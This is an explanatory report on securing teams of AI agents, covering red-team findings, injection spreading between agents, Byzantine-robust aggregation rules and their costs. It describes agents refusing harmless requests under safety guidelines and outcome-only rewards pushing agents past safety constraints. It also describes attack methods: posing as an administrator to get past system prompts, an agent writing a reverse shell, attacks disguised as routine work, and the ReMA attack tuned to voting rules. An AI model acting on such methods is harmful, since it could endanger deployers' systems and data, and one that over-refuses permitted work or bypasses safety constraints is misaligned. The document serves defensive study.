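NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes what the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, met in six months of testing. The agents ranged from coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Those that the team could exploit typically had some of the same faults:

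- People could use an agent without having any right to the credentials it held.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and keys in plain text.

NVIDIA gives no counts, and people used most of the agents through chat, so these findings do not show how common the faults are in teams of agents. They do show where developers put their effort, since the protection the red team met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes with a second model to judge the requests.

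The testers often got past this by saying that they were debugging or were administrators. One agent wrote and ran a reverse shell for them. A judging model also tends to approve routine commands, such as installing a software package, even though an attacker can put any code in a package. Restrictions outside the model worked better. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack, and limits on outgoing connections forced the testers to do everything slowly through the agent. Even then, they could often persuade it to reveal credentials in the chat.

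A good system prompt is still worth having. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a Google study (Roshan and Nagesh, 2026), compared two versions of a multi-agent coding assistant. One had no special security instructions, and the other gave every agent the same security guidelines, about 500 tokens long. With the guidelines, the success rate of more than 150 single-message attacks fell from 19.5% to 2.6%. Of 32 attacks that unfolded over a conversation, the number that succeeded fell from 24 (75.0%) to 15 (46.9%).

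A page of guidelines prevents most of the simple attacks, and a framework could easily include one by default. But attackers who could hold a conversation still succeeded nearly half the time. Roshan and Nagesh found that as direct requests stopped working, attackers succeeded by presenting the harmful step as part of the assistant's normal job. Hagag and colleagues saw something similar when teams divided harmful requests into routine-looking parts. The guidelines help an agent recognise an attack, but an attack disguised as routine work shows few signs of being one.

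### How far "rarely" is justified

Vendors have added many protections since the first agent frameworks appeared. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists some of them. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above text from outsiders. Some products let users grant one-time rather than permanent access to a tool, or send an agent to the web without their logins. Others block links that could leak private data, or steer users towards a directory of vetted tools. CaMeL goes further than any of these by enforcing its rules in ordinary code, but its guarantee did not hold when agents exchanged messages in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

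The Forum has an interest in showing that its members take security seriously, but it does not present the problem as solved. It acknowledges that protection depends on careful implementation as well as the protocols, and that people cannot realistically review every output when many agents work in parallel and influence each other. Approval requests may only look like oversight if users click through them without reading.

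The designers of MCP and A2A planned for dishonest participants, which is why MCP has rules on tokens and A2A has signed cards. A2A also stops one approval from silently covering later messages. "Rarely" applies more narrowly, to whether a team of agents will resist hostile content relayed by its own members without extra work by the people who deploy it. Neither protocol ensures this resistance, and the frameworks in the 2025 experiments did not provide it by default. It remains unproven for the current versions of the major frameworks, so a buyer should ask each vendor what happens when a trusted agent forwards an untrusted request.

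## Why is robustness so often left out?

Making a team of agents resist hostile content that its own members relay is mostly extra work for whoever deploys it. It can make the agents less useful, it rarely improves their benchmark scores, and some of the benefit goes to other companies. Researchers have measured the drawbacks of some defences, but the evidence about incentives is less direct and consists of economic arguments and what developers choose to measure. Leaving the defences out is also reasonable for some systems.

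### Customers pay for flexibility

If every invoice arrived in the same format, a company could pay them with ordinary software. Companies use agents because agents can handle unusual requests, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar layout or a supplier asking to split a payment. But an attack is an unusual request too, so an agent that grows more suspicious of such requests will also turn down honest ones, which are far more common.

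*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager called Atlas and an agent that operates a robot. Shortly after the team began a normal research task, an attacker sent one of the other five agents an instruction designed to cause an explosion. The attack succeeded if the team ordered the robot to carry out the dangerous reaction, so the instruction usually had to pass from agent to agent first. The researchers tested 12 versions of the instruction three times each, for a total of 36 runs per pairing of a model and a defence.

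None of the four defences mentioned explosions. Two of them added safety guidelines to every agent's system prompt. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two, which the paper calls vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious request safely. In the passive version the agent had refused the request, and in the active version it had also warned the other agents.

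To measure the downside, the researchers gave 30 agents from the middle of ordinary runs six odd but harmless instructions each. The table shows the averages across five OpenAI models from 2024 and the results for one of them, the August version of GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attacks that failed, average | Harmless requests followed, average | Attacks that failed, GPT-4o | Harmless requests followed, GPT-4o |
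|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% | 81% | 92% |
| Passive guidelines | 87% | 52% | 100% | 26% |
| Active guidelines | 88% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| Passive false memory | 83% | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Active false memory | 90% | 88% | 94% | 92% |

With the active guidelines, GPT-4o's team stopped every attack, but its agents also rejected five out of six harmless requests. Suppose such a team receives 1,000 unusual but harmless requests for every attack. The guidelines would make it refuse 750 more of those requests and would prevent the attack about one time in five, because most attacks fail even without the guidelines. That is nearly 3,900 extra refusals for each attack prevented. A laboratory might accept this to avoid an explosion, but a company worried about misfiled expense claims would not. Its staff would also notice the refusals every day, but might never learn of the attack that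 failed.

The false memories had almost no such drawback, so a security tax is not inevitable. But they were not a dependable defence. GPT-4o mini failed half the time with or without the passive version. The attacks were simple, and nobody rewrote them to get around the memories. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following odd instructions is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

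People sometimes describe the tax more broadly than this experiment supports. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) defines it as an observed tradeoff in which stronger coordination controls and monitoring reduce harm but make the team worse at its tasks. The laboratory experiment tested neither controls nor monitoring and did not measure task performance. Other studies have found no obvious tradeoff between security and performance. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) presents a secure rule for combining agents' answers that performs about as well as ordinary rules when nobody is attacking. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, giving the fully connected group a shared memory raised its success on ordinary tasks from 81% to 98%, while harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%.

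The experiments therefore show that general suspicion makes agents much less useful. It is also the easiest defence to add, since it takes only a paragraph in a system prompt. A developer who tries it and sees the refusals may conclude that all security measures reduce usefulness this much.

### Free text hides where a request came from

Agents that exchange ordinary language can take on work that nobody planned for. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider free-form communication essential to this generality and also a source of new threats. The expenses team could avoid the threat by passing along only forms with fields for the claimant, the amount and the account number. These forms would keep out a planted sentence, but they would also keep out a supplier's note asking to split a payment.

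Free text also changes as agents pass it on. In the chemistry laboratory, malicious instructions spread mostly as reworded variants. In one run, the attacker's message began as an urgent order to drop all other projects. Two agents later, Atlas asked the robot's operator to prepare for the reaction and to follow the safety protocols "as confirmed with Faraday", the agent that had originally passed on the attacker's order. A filter that looked for the original wording would have missed the final message, which read like a routine task whose safety had already been confirmed.

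This explains why robustness is difficult better than it explains why developers leave it out. Ordinary software could record the source of each message, even if the model didn't use that information. Tracking sources becomes harder when an agent summarises ten emails and one of them is hostile. Either the record marks the whole summary as untrusted, which may stop the team from acting on it, or somebody has to work out which sentence came from which email. Developers can't switch on a setting that does this well.

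### Benchmarks count finished tasks

Developers compare multi-agent systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names three that researchers commonly use: GAIA, which consists of problems for a general assistant; SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs; and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks. All three measure whether the system reached the goal, but not how well it resists attack.

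These benchmarks barely test teamwork, let alone security. When Chen and colleagues examined 50 tasks from each, 98% of those from GAIA and SWE-bench Verified were either a single piece of work or steps done mostly in sequence. Their own benchmark requires agents to coordinate, but it too reports only partial progress and the share of tasks fully resolved.

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines teamwork more closely, scoring the final output, the milestones each agent helped to reach, and the quality of communication and planning. It also includes Werewolf, a game in which some players deceive the others. Of these five benchmarks, this comes closest to including a hostile member, but the players know they have enemies, and deception is part of the game. In the coding tasks, nobody tries to sabotage the program. A team could still score well if its software worked but contained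 a hidden function for listing the user's files, as in the message-tampering experiments of He and colleagues.

Scoring only the outcome can do more than overlook security. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that it encourages agents to bypass safety constraints whenever that helps them finish, because an unsafe solution counts as much as a safe one. The incentive is most direct when developers train a model on the score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* sorts the rewards used to train teams of agents into eight families, such as rewards for the team's result, for good use of tools and for efficient delegation. Resisting an attacker is not one of the families. The survey's main worked example is the reward for the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model:

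r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The first term rewards success at the task, the second rewards real speed gains from working in parallel, and the third rewards assistants that finish their work. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for task success. Nothing in this formula penalises an orchestrator that follows a planted instruction but still reaches a correct result, though the developers may well train the model for safety at another stage.

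Researchers mostly study the security of agent teams separately from how well the teams do their tasks. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 42 test an attack or failure, and only 16 of those also test a defence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 safety benchmarks and found that 24 report safety alone, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, and 3 combine them. Six of the nine that focus on multi-agent risks report safety alone. A team could do very well on a safety-only benchmark by refusing every request, or on a task benchmark by obeying every request, so a buyer can't use either result alone to find a team that is both safe and useful. *WeClawArena* (2026), by contrast, tests collaboration and security in the same settings. In one, trading agents must vote before placing an order while an attacker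 plants false market evidence.

The best-known study of why agent teams fail also leaves out attackers. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs in seven frameworks and derived 14 failure modes from a close analysis of 150 of them. The modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Annotators agreed closely on how to apply them (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study defines failure as not achieving the task, and none of the 14 modes involves someone trying to make the team fail.

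But an attack can produce the same symptoms. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for agent teams, matches several attacks to these modes. An agent that drifts away from its task may have read planted text, retrieved a poisoned memory or made something up. A developer who sees the drift in a log and treats it as a mistake might clarify the agent's role description, which would do little to stop an attacker who had planted text.

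A more innocent explanation for the emphasis on task success is that agent teams often don't work very well yet, so developers focus on fixing that first. Cemri and colleagues started from the observation that these teams often barely outperform single agents on popular benchmarks. No system that Chen and colleagues tested fully resolved more than three of their 48 tasks, and a single agent also resolved three.

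### Those who could prevent a loss may not bear it

If a forged invoice makes the expenses team pay a thief, the company that put the team together loses the money. Several other businesses could have helped prevent the payment, including the model developer, the framework maker and the policy checker vendor.

Suppose the vendor could spend $20,000 on a safeguard that lowers the company's chance of a $1 million loss by five percentage points. The safeguard saves $50,000 on average, so it is worth building. But if the vendor bears only a tenth of the loss, through refunds and lost business, the safeguard saves the vendor $5,000 on average, and the vendor has no financial reason to build it.

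*Why Information Security is Hard*, by the security engineer Ross Anderson, made this argument about computers in general in 2001. It compares how countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

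The same essay describes other pressures that apply to agents. Being early matters in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, so it can be rational to release it now and secure it in a later version. A platform also needs outside developers to build on it, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Google responded to much the same pressure when it left the new host check in its MCP Toolbox open by default.

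Buyers could counteract this by paying more for robust products, but only if they could recognise them. Anderson uses an example from economics, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay about $2,000, the average value. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so only bad cars remain. Robustness is at least as hard to judge as the condition of an engine, particularly when the usual benchmarks don't measure it.

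It is less certain how well this fits agents. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that incentives matter as much as technical design once a system joins machines whose owners have different interests. A supplier's billing agent talking to the expenses team is such a system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, confirms that control is divided, with individual developers often controlling only some of the models, tools, design and deployment. HubSpot, for instance, controls how its Breeze Agent coordinates work, but may leave the agent's design to customers and have only a partial view of how they use it. For most of the 30 agents, developers had disclosed no safety evaluations. The survey shows who controls what, but not who pays when something goes wrong. Testing the economic argument properly would require data on contracts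 and losses.

A company can shift some of the loss to its vendors by contract. To enforce the contract, the company would have to show which agent was at fault, which is hard when every agent acted correctly on the input it received.

### Each field has part of the theory

Someone who wanted to build a robust team from established results would have to combine several fields, and agents break an assumption in each.

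Distributed computing has protocols that still work when a limited number of members behave arbitrarily, but they assume that the other members follow an exact program and that every message has a fixed meaning. With AI agents, two honest members may word the same correct answer differently, and an honest one can turn hostile partway through a run after reading an invoice containing malicious instructions. Cryptography can show who sent a message, or let several parties compute a result without trusting one another, but it does not ensure that their inputs are true. Much of the large machine learning literature on resisting attacks is about small changes to one input of a single model, whereas someone attacking a team of agents can write anything and revise it after seeing the reply.

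Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that each field addresses only a fragment of the problem. They have some reason to emphasise this gap, because they are proposing a new field to fill it, but Hagag and colleagues also warn that guarantees that rely on messages having fixed meanings may not carry over. The gap can be bridged. For example, Wang and colleagues replace exact agreement between answers with similarity of meaning, and prove limits on how far hostile members can move the result.

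Much of what goes wrong in practice could be prevented without new theory, for example by putting a login on a database or keeping passwords away from an agent that reads email. Experts also seem aware of the problem. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 515 specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security, and 53 responded. Work on interactions between agents consistently ranked high. Respondents also rated access control and supply-chain security as very important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much there. The results are only a rough guide, since even the top-ranked areas had between three and nine ratings each, but they suggest that some of the missing work is expensive engineering, too large for a typical research grant.

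### When a closed system can do without it

Defences are worth paying for only if an attacker has some way in. A manufacturer might use agents to summarise readings from its own factory sensors. It wrote every agent, the agents read only numbers from machines it controls, and they can only produce a report for an engineer. Signed messages and repeated votes would slow these agents down and protect them from little except a dishonest employee or an intruder on the company network. Ordinary access controls already deal with most of that risk, so the manufacturer can reasonably go without the extra defences.

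The argument depends on what the agents read as well as who owns them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that have no connection to each other, each with a different user and its own private memory. An attack can still spread through the documents that their users create and share, when one assistant puts the hostile content into a new document and another reads it. A company could therefore buy all its assistants from one supplier, keep them on an internal network and still have an open system, as long as its staff work on files from outside.

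Closed systems also tend to open up. The manufacturer might later add a supplier's agent to order spare parts, or let the team read maintenance emails. Wang and colleagues list agents from untrusted third parties and agents run by different organisations among the ways an attacker can gain a member. Someone has to notice that the original reason for leaving out the defences no longer holds, which is easier if the designers wrote that reason down. Separation can also fail without anyone deciding to open the system. Wu and colleagues found that a default setting had put two supposedly isolated containers on the same network.

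### Will stronger models make it unnecessary?

A company might also decide to wait for better models. Fixed attacks had low success rates against recent GPT models in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues and in browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, which gives some support to waiting.

However, resistance does not rise automatically with capability. In the undefended chemistry laboratory, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each withstood 86% of attacks, and both versions of GPT-4o withstood 81%. Each model had 36 runs, so these gaps could be chance, and GPT-3.5 may sometimes have failed to carry out an attack it had accepted. But the results show no sign that the more capable models were safer. It is also unclear which model counts as the strongest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks, which test whether a model recognises unsafe behavior, resists planted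 instructions and refuses harmful tasks. The benchmarks ranked the models differently, so a company that chose a model by one score might get one that did worse on the risk it faced.

Anderson gives a reason to expect that attackers will keep finding bugs. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is almost certainly not among them. (The essay gives 100,000 and 10%, but its assumptions lead to the lower figures.) Training a model against one known attack at a time has the same weakness.

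The essay mentions two ways around this problem. One is a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs. Better models may be such a fix for crude injections, which now fail almost everywhere, but participants in the 2026 competition still got past all 13 models they attacked. The other is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that platform vendors would do this, because it makes applications harder to write and so drives developers away. The company that deploys the expenses team has more reason to do it, because it would lose the money if an attack succeeded. A few lines of code that block payments to unregistered accounts would reduce its flexibility only slightly, because legitimate requests to pay such accounts should be rare.

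## How can a group reach a sound answer when some members are hostile?

A few lines of code can check whether an account is in the register, but the company needs a model to judge whether a claim is reasonable, and it may not want to depend on only one. It could give the claim to several agents and combine their answers using a procedure called an aggregation rule. The simplest is majority voting, which fails quickly as hostile members join, as the example of the five checkers showed. Other rules have guarantees that hold as long as no more than f of the n agents are hostile, where f is called the fault bound.

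Researchers in distributed computing have proved results about fault bounds since around 1980, though only some of them carry over to AI agents.

### The Byzantine generals

The field takes its vocabulary from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants by messenger. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor, who can say anything and tell different people different things. The loyal participants need a procedure that makes all loyal lieutenants follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

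With three people and one traitor, no such procedure exists. Suppose lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant B reports having heard "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander told them different things, and A can't tell which. If B is lying, the commander is loyal and A has to attack. The other case looks the same to A, so A has to attack there too. By the same reasoning, if B did hear "retreat", B has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

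In a group of one commander and three lieutenants, the loyal members can still agree on an order if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, so each has three reports, and then follows the majority. If the commander is loyal, at least two of each loyal lieutenant's reports are true, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

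In general, the number of hostile members, f, must be less than a third of the group. If 3f generals could tolerate f traitors, then three people could each play the parts of f generals and tolerate one traitor among themselves, which is impossible. Four agents can tolerate one hostile member, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three.

This bound applies when members have to agree among themselves. If the expenses team had no planner, for example, a hostile checker could tell the payment agent "approved" and tell whoever keeps the records "refused". The team's planner collects every answer, so a hostile checker gains nothing by telling different colleagues different things, and the honest checkers only need to outnumber the hostile ones. However, an attacker who controls the planner controls the result.

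Signatures remove the ambiguity that defeats the group of three. If the commander signs every order, B cannot forge one. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants discover this when they compare what they received, and both can fall back on a default such as "retreat". As long as signed messages arrive by a known deadline, the loyal members can agree despite any number of traitors. If messages can be late by an unknown amount, nobody can tell a silent traitor from a slow messenger, and traitors must again make up less than one third of the group, even with signatures.

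Agents can agree on a bad order. If a hostile agent that reads the mail reports a false account number, the other agents can follow the protocol perfectly and still all agree on that number.

### Why honest answers have to be comparable

Engineers use these results to protect ordinary software by replication. They run the same program on several computers and give every copy the same inputs in the same order. Honest copies then produce identical outputs. If at most f copies are hostile, any output that f + 1 copies agree on comes from at least one honest copy and is therefore correct. With 2f + 1 copies, the honest ones can always supply f + 1 matching outputs.

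Language models break both steps of this argument. Honest checkers may word the same answer differently, so a program that looks for identical text will find no match. An honest checker can also be wrong, so f + 1 matching answers no longer guarantee a correct one.

For some questions, a designer can require answers in a fixed form, such as "approve" or "refuse" with an amount and an account number, so that ordinary code can compare them exactly. This doesn't work for a summary, a legal analysis or a program, because two good answers may have almost no wording in common. Rules for free text therefore need another way to tell which answers support each other or which is best, and an attacker can target each of these methods.

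### Can agents simply talk until they agree?

Capable agents might not need a formal protocol if they could reach agreement through discussion. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this on a very easy task, in which no agent had any reason to prefer one number over another. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason that everyone could read, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded if all honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it.

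An ordinary program could reach agreement in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. With no attacker present, the language models succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

Warning agents about attackers also hurt their performance. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions didn't mention hostile agents and in 59.1% when the instructions said some might be present, although none were. The warned groups took about twice as long. The safety guidelines in the chemistry laboratory had a similar drawback because they made agents refuse harmless requests.

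Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones. A single hostile agent made agreement much rarer. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely stopped on an invalid result. Timeouts are less of a threat to integrity, since a payment team that stalls at least keeps its money. But the experiment shows little about how well these groups resist steering, because the hostile agents were told to prevent agreement, not to steer the group to a number of their choice. The stopping rule also made stalling easy. With four hostile agents among twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

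Both models are small, and much stronger existing models may well find this game easy. Designers don't have to rely on that, though, because ordinary code can count votes, check signatures and enforce deadlines. The models then need to make only the judgements that code cannot.

### Relying on each agent's confidence

A group can choose between free-text answers by asking how confident each agent is. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule in which every agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Agents first switch to the answer of any neighbour that is more confident. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

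In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations as the model answers and estimates whether the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, six of them bad. With the classifier, the group answered every question correctly, both in school mathematics and in judging whether a request was safe, whatever the topology. With stated confidence, it got 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

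Tolerating six bad members out of seven does not contradict the limit of one third, because that limit applies to members that may do anything, and these bad members were mostly weaker models. In one setup, the good agent ran on GPT-4o mini and the bad ones on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In another, the good agent ran on Llama 3.1 and the bad ones on Llama 3. The weaker models tried to answer correctly and did not lie about their confidence.

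The test was also small, with only ten questions per subject, which the researchers had picked because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones wrong. Even so, in the fully connected group the seven agents averaged 70% on mathematics before they exchanged anything. If the good agent was right every time, the six bad ones were right 65% of the time, which is more often than hostile agents would be expected to be. The experiment shows that a group can often find its most competent member, which is useful for reliability, but it provides little evidence about security.

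An attacker can defeat the stated-confidence version by claiming to be certain. Because the rule averages confidence and ignores the number of supporters, an answer from one agent that claims 1.0 beats an answer from six that honestly report 0.95. The classifier is harder to manipulate, but the company needs access to the internals of every agent's model, which an outside vendor is unlikely to provide.

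### What happens when one agent lies about its confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, put such a liar into the group. It replayed wrong or irrelevant answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared the stated-confidence rule with their own, called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which the receivers judge each message and ignore what the sender claims about it. An agent following this rule goes through these steps:

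1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer itself.
4. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to F of them.
5. It revises its answer using the remaining ones and their scores, then scores the result.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for T rounds. F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer wants each agent to tolerate. It plays the same role as f, but counts bad members among an agent's neighbours rather than in the whole group. The method comes from older algorithms in which sensors agree on a number by discarding extreme readings and averaging the rest.

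The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents, including the hostile ones, before and after the exchange in a fully connected group. In the first five tests, the group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar. In the last test, it had four strong agents and three liars.

| Test | Strong model | Stated confidence | Receivers score and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
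| Commonsense, five full test sets | Qwen3-4B | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |
| Mathematics, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Competition mathematics, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| Competition mathematics, HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

A single lying agent lowered accuracy under a rule that had apparently worked with six bad members. Accuracy fell in every test, from 69.0% to 14.3% on only 30 questions and by 12 points on the full commonsense sets. A stronger model did not help, because the rule made good agents give up correct answers for the liar's. On HMMT-25, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 agents fell from 100% to 10%.

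Filtering by the receivers prevented nearly all of this damage. The benefit of the exchange itself is less clear. On HMMT-25, all four honest agents began with the right answer to every problem, so a simple majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds of scoring and revising, the honest majority was right on 93% of the problems. The exchange helped on MATH-500, where the weak agents improved from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%.

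The rule takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, because each agent answers once and then makes one scoring call and one revision call per round. Seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds and 91 for the six rounds used in the experiments, compared with seven for a plain vote. Scoring calls also get longer as agents gain neighbours, since each one covers all the answers an agent has received.

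### Who has to hear from whom

An agent with only F neighbours may discard every message it receives and go on revising its answer alone. Lee and colleagues therefore require a topology that is "(F + 1)-robust", which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, however small, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. This prevents the agents from splitting into two groups that both stop hearing from outsiders after each agent has discarded F messages.

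A fully connected group of seven meets this condition for F = 3. The expenses team's star fails it even for F = 1, because any two agents at the edge of the star, each taken as a group of one, have only the planner as a neighbour. A chain fails for the same reason, since the agents at its two ends have only one neighbour each. The condition gives a more exact reason to distrust chains than the experiments with hostile members did, and it shows that a star can't use this method, however good its agents are.

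When no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, the condition guarantees that information can still spread from at least one agent to all the others after filtering, and that the answers an agent keeps score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The final answer can still be wrong, because the scores come from a language model. If the model gives a false answer a high score, the filter keeps that answer and may discard a true one instead.

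The lying agent in these experiments replayed stored answers, whereas a real attacker would tailor its answers to the model that scores them. Huang and colleagues found that a comment marking a bug as corrected was enough to make agents accept the faulty code. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversary, and warn that an overconfident agent can reject correct answers from its neighbours and stay wrong.

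### Using a separate panel of judges

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) describe DecentLLMs, a design in which workers answer a question independently and other agents, called evaluators, score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. In earlier designs, a leader proposed one answer for the others to vote on, so a series of hostile leaders could repeatedly delay the result. DecentLLMs has no leader and compares all the answers at once.

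All messages carry signatures, and a broadcast protocol stops a worker from sending different answers to different evaluators. These protections rely on a known limit on delays. Because some models take much longer than others, Jo and Park recommend a generous time limit.

Each evaluator gives an answer a list of scores, and the group combines these lists by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With an average, one evaluator could shift the result a long way by giving an extreme score. The geometric median limits this influence as long as most evaluators are honest.

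In one worked example, a hostile evaluator gave a hostile worker's answer 100 out of 100 and everyone else's answers zero. The hostile answer's combined score was only 28.5, and a correct answer won with 88.2. Jo and Park then added more hostile evaluators to the eight honest ones. The correct answer won against up to six of them, but the hostile answer won once there were seven.

At that point honest evaluators still had a majority of eight to seven, but the hostile evaluators all gave the same scores while the honest ones disagreed widely. Honest evaluators scored one correct answer anywhere from 19 to 100, and a wrong answer ended up with a higher combined score than two correct ones. A bare majority is not enough when honest members disagree. The hostile answers were easy to spot, since Jo and Park made them by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random.

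### An attack written for the aggregation rule

Wang and colleagues built an attack, ReMA, that accounts for the aggregation rule. The attacker sets up a private copy of the team, or a guess at it. One model writes candidate answers for the hostile members, the copy combines them with honest answers, and another model judges how close the result came to the attacker's goal and explains what went wrong. The attacker keeps the best candidates, rewrites them, and repeats the process for 15 rounds.

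The main tests used 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each subtask went to ten agents running a mix of recent models, and in one group of ten, two members were hostile. The researchers also varied what the attacker knew about the honest agents' answers, the aggregation rule and the manager's model.

Older attacks on DecentLLMs' scoring rule made the final answer wrong in at most about 15% of tasks. ReMA made it wrong in about half of the tasks when the attacker knew none of these things, and in 90% to 94% when the attacker knew all of them. The judges were honest, and only two of the ten members were hostile, well below one third. The attack worked because it found answers that the judges scored highly.

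Other rules did no better. When the manager summarised all the answers, an attacker with no inside knowledge spoiled 61% of the news tasks. Answers that Wang and colleagues had prepared against the stated-confidence version also defeated the version that used Zheng and colleagues' confidence classifier 83% of the time.

### Choosing the answer closest to the others

SecMAS, the rule that Wang and colleagues propose, picks the answer that most resembles the others, without judging its quality. It assumes that honest agents will mostly give similar answers. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

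In a group of m agents, SecMAS scores each answer by adding up its similarities to the m − f − 2 other answers most like it. It then selects the answer with the highest score.

The number m − f − 2 matters because hostile members can support each other. With ten agents and f = 2, each answer has six neighbours. At most one neighbour of a hostile answer is also hostile, so at least five are honest. If the honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, each scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. If the two hostile answers are identical but have a similarity of 0.6 to the honest ones, each scores 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0 and loses. To win, a hostile answer would need an average similarity above 0.88 to five honest answers, which is close to the 0.9 that honest answers have to each other.

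SecMAS adapts Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017 for training one model across many computers. Each computer sends a vector (a list of numbers) of proposed changes to the model, and a hostile computer can send a harmful one. Krum selects the vector with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. For vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so minimizing total distance is the same as maximizing total similarity. SecMAS is therefore mathematically equivalent to Krum applied to scaled embeddings. Wang and colleagues add the conversion from text to numbers and an analysis of the resulting guarantees for agents.

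SecMAS did far better than the other rules in the experiments. The ReMA attack succeeded against it in at most 2% of tasks, even when the attacker knew the rule, the manager's model and all the honest answers. Attacks still rarely worked when three of the ten members were hostile.

However, the designer has to choose f, and too low a value can make SecMAS vulnerable, as happened when the researchers set f to 1 and two members were hostile. They suggest setting f to m/2 − 1, or 4 for a group of ten, because this hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers.

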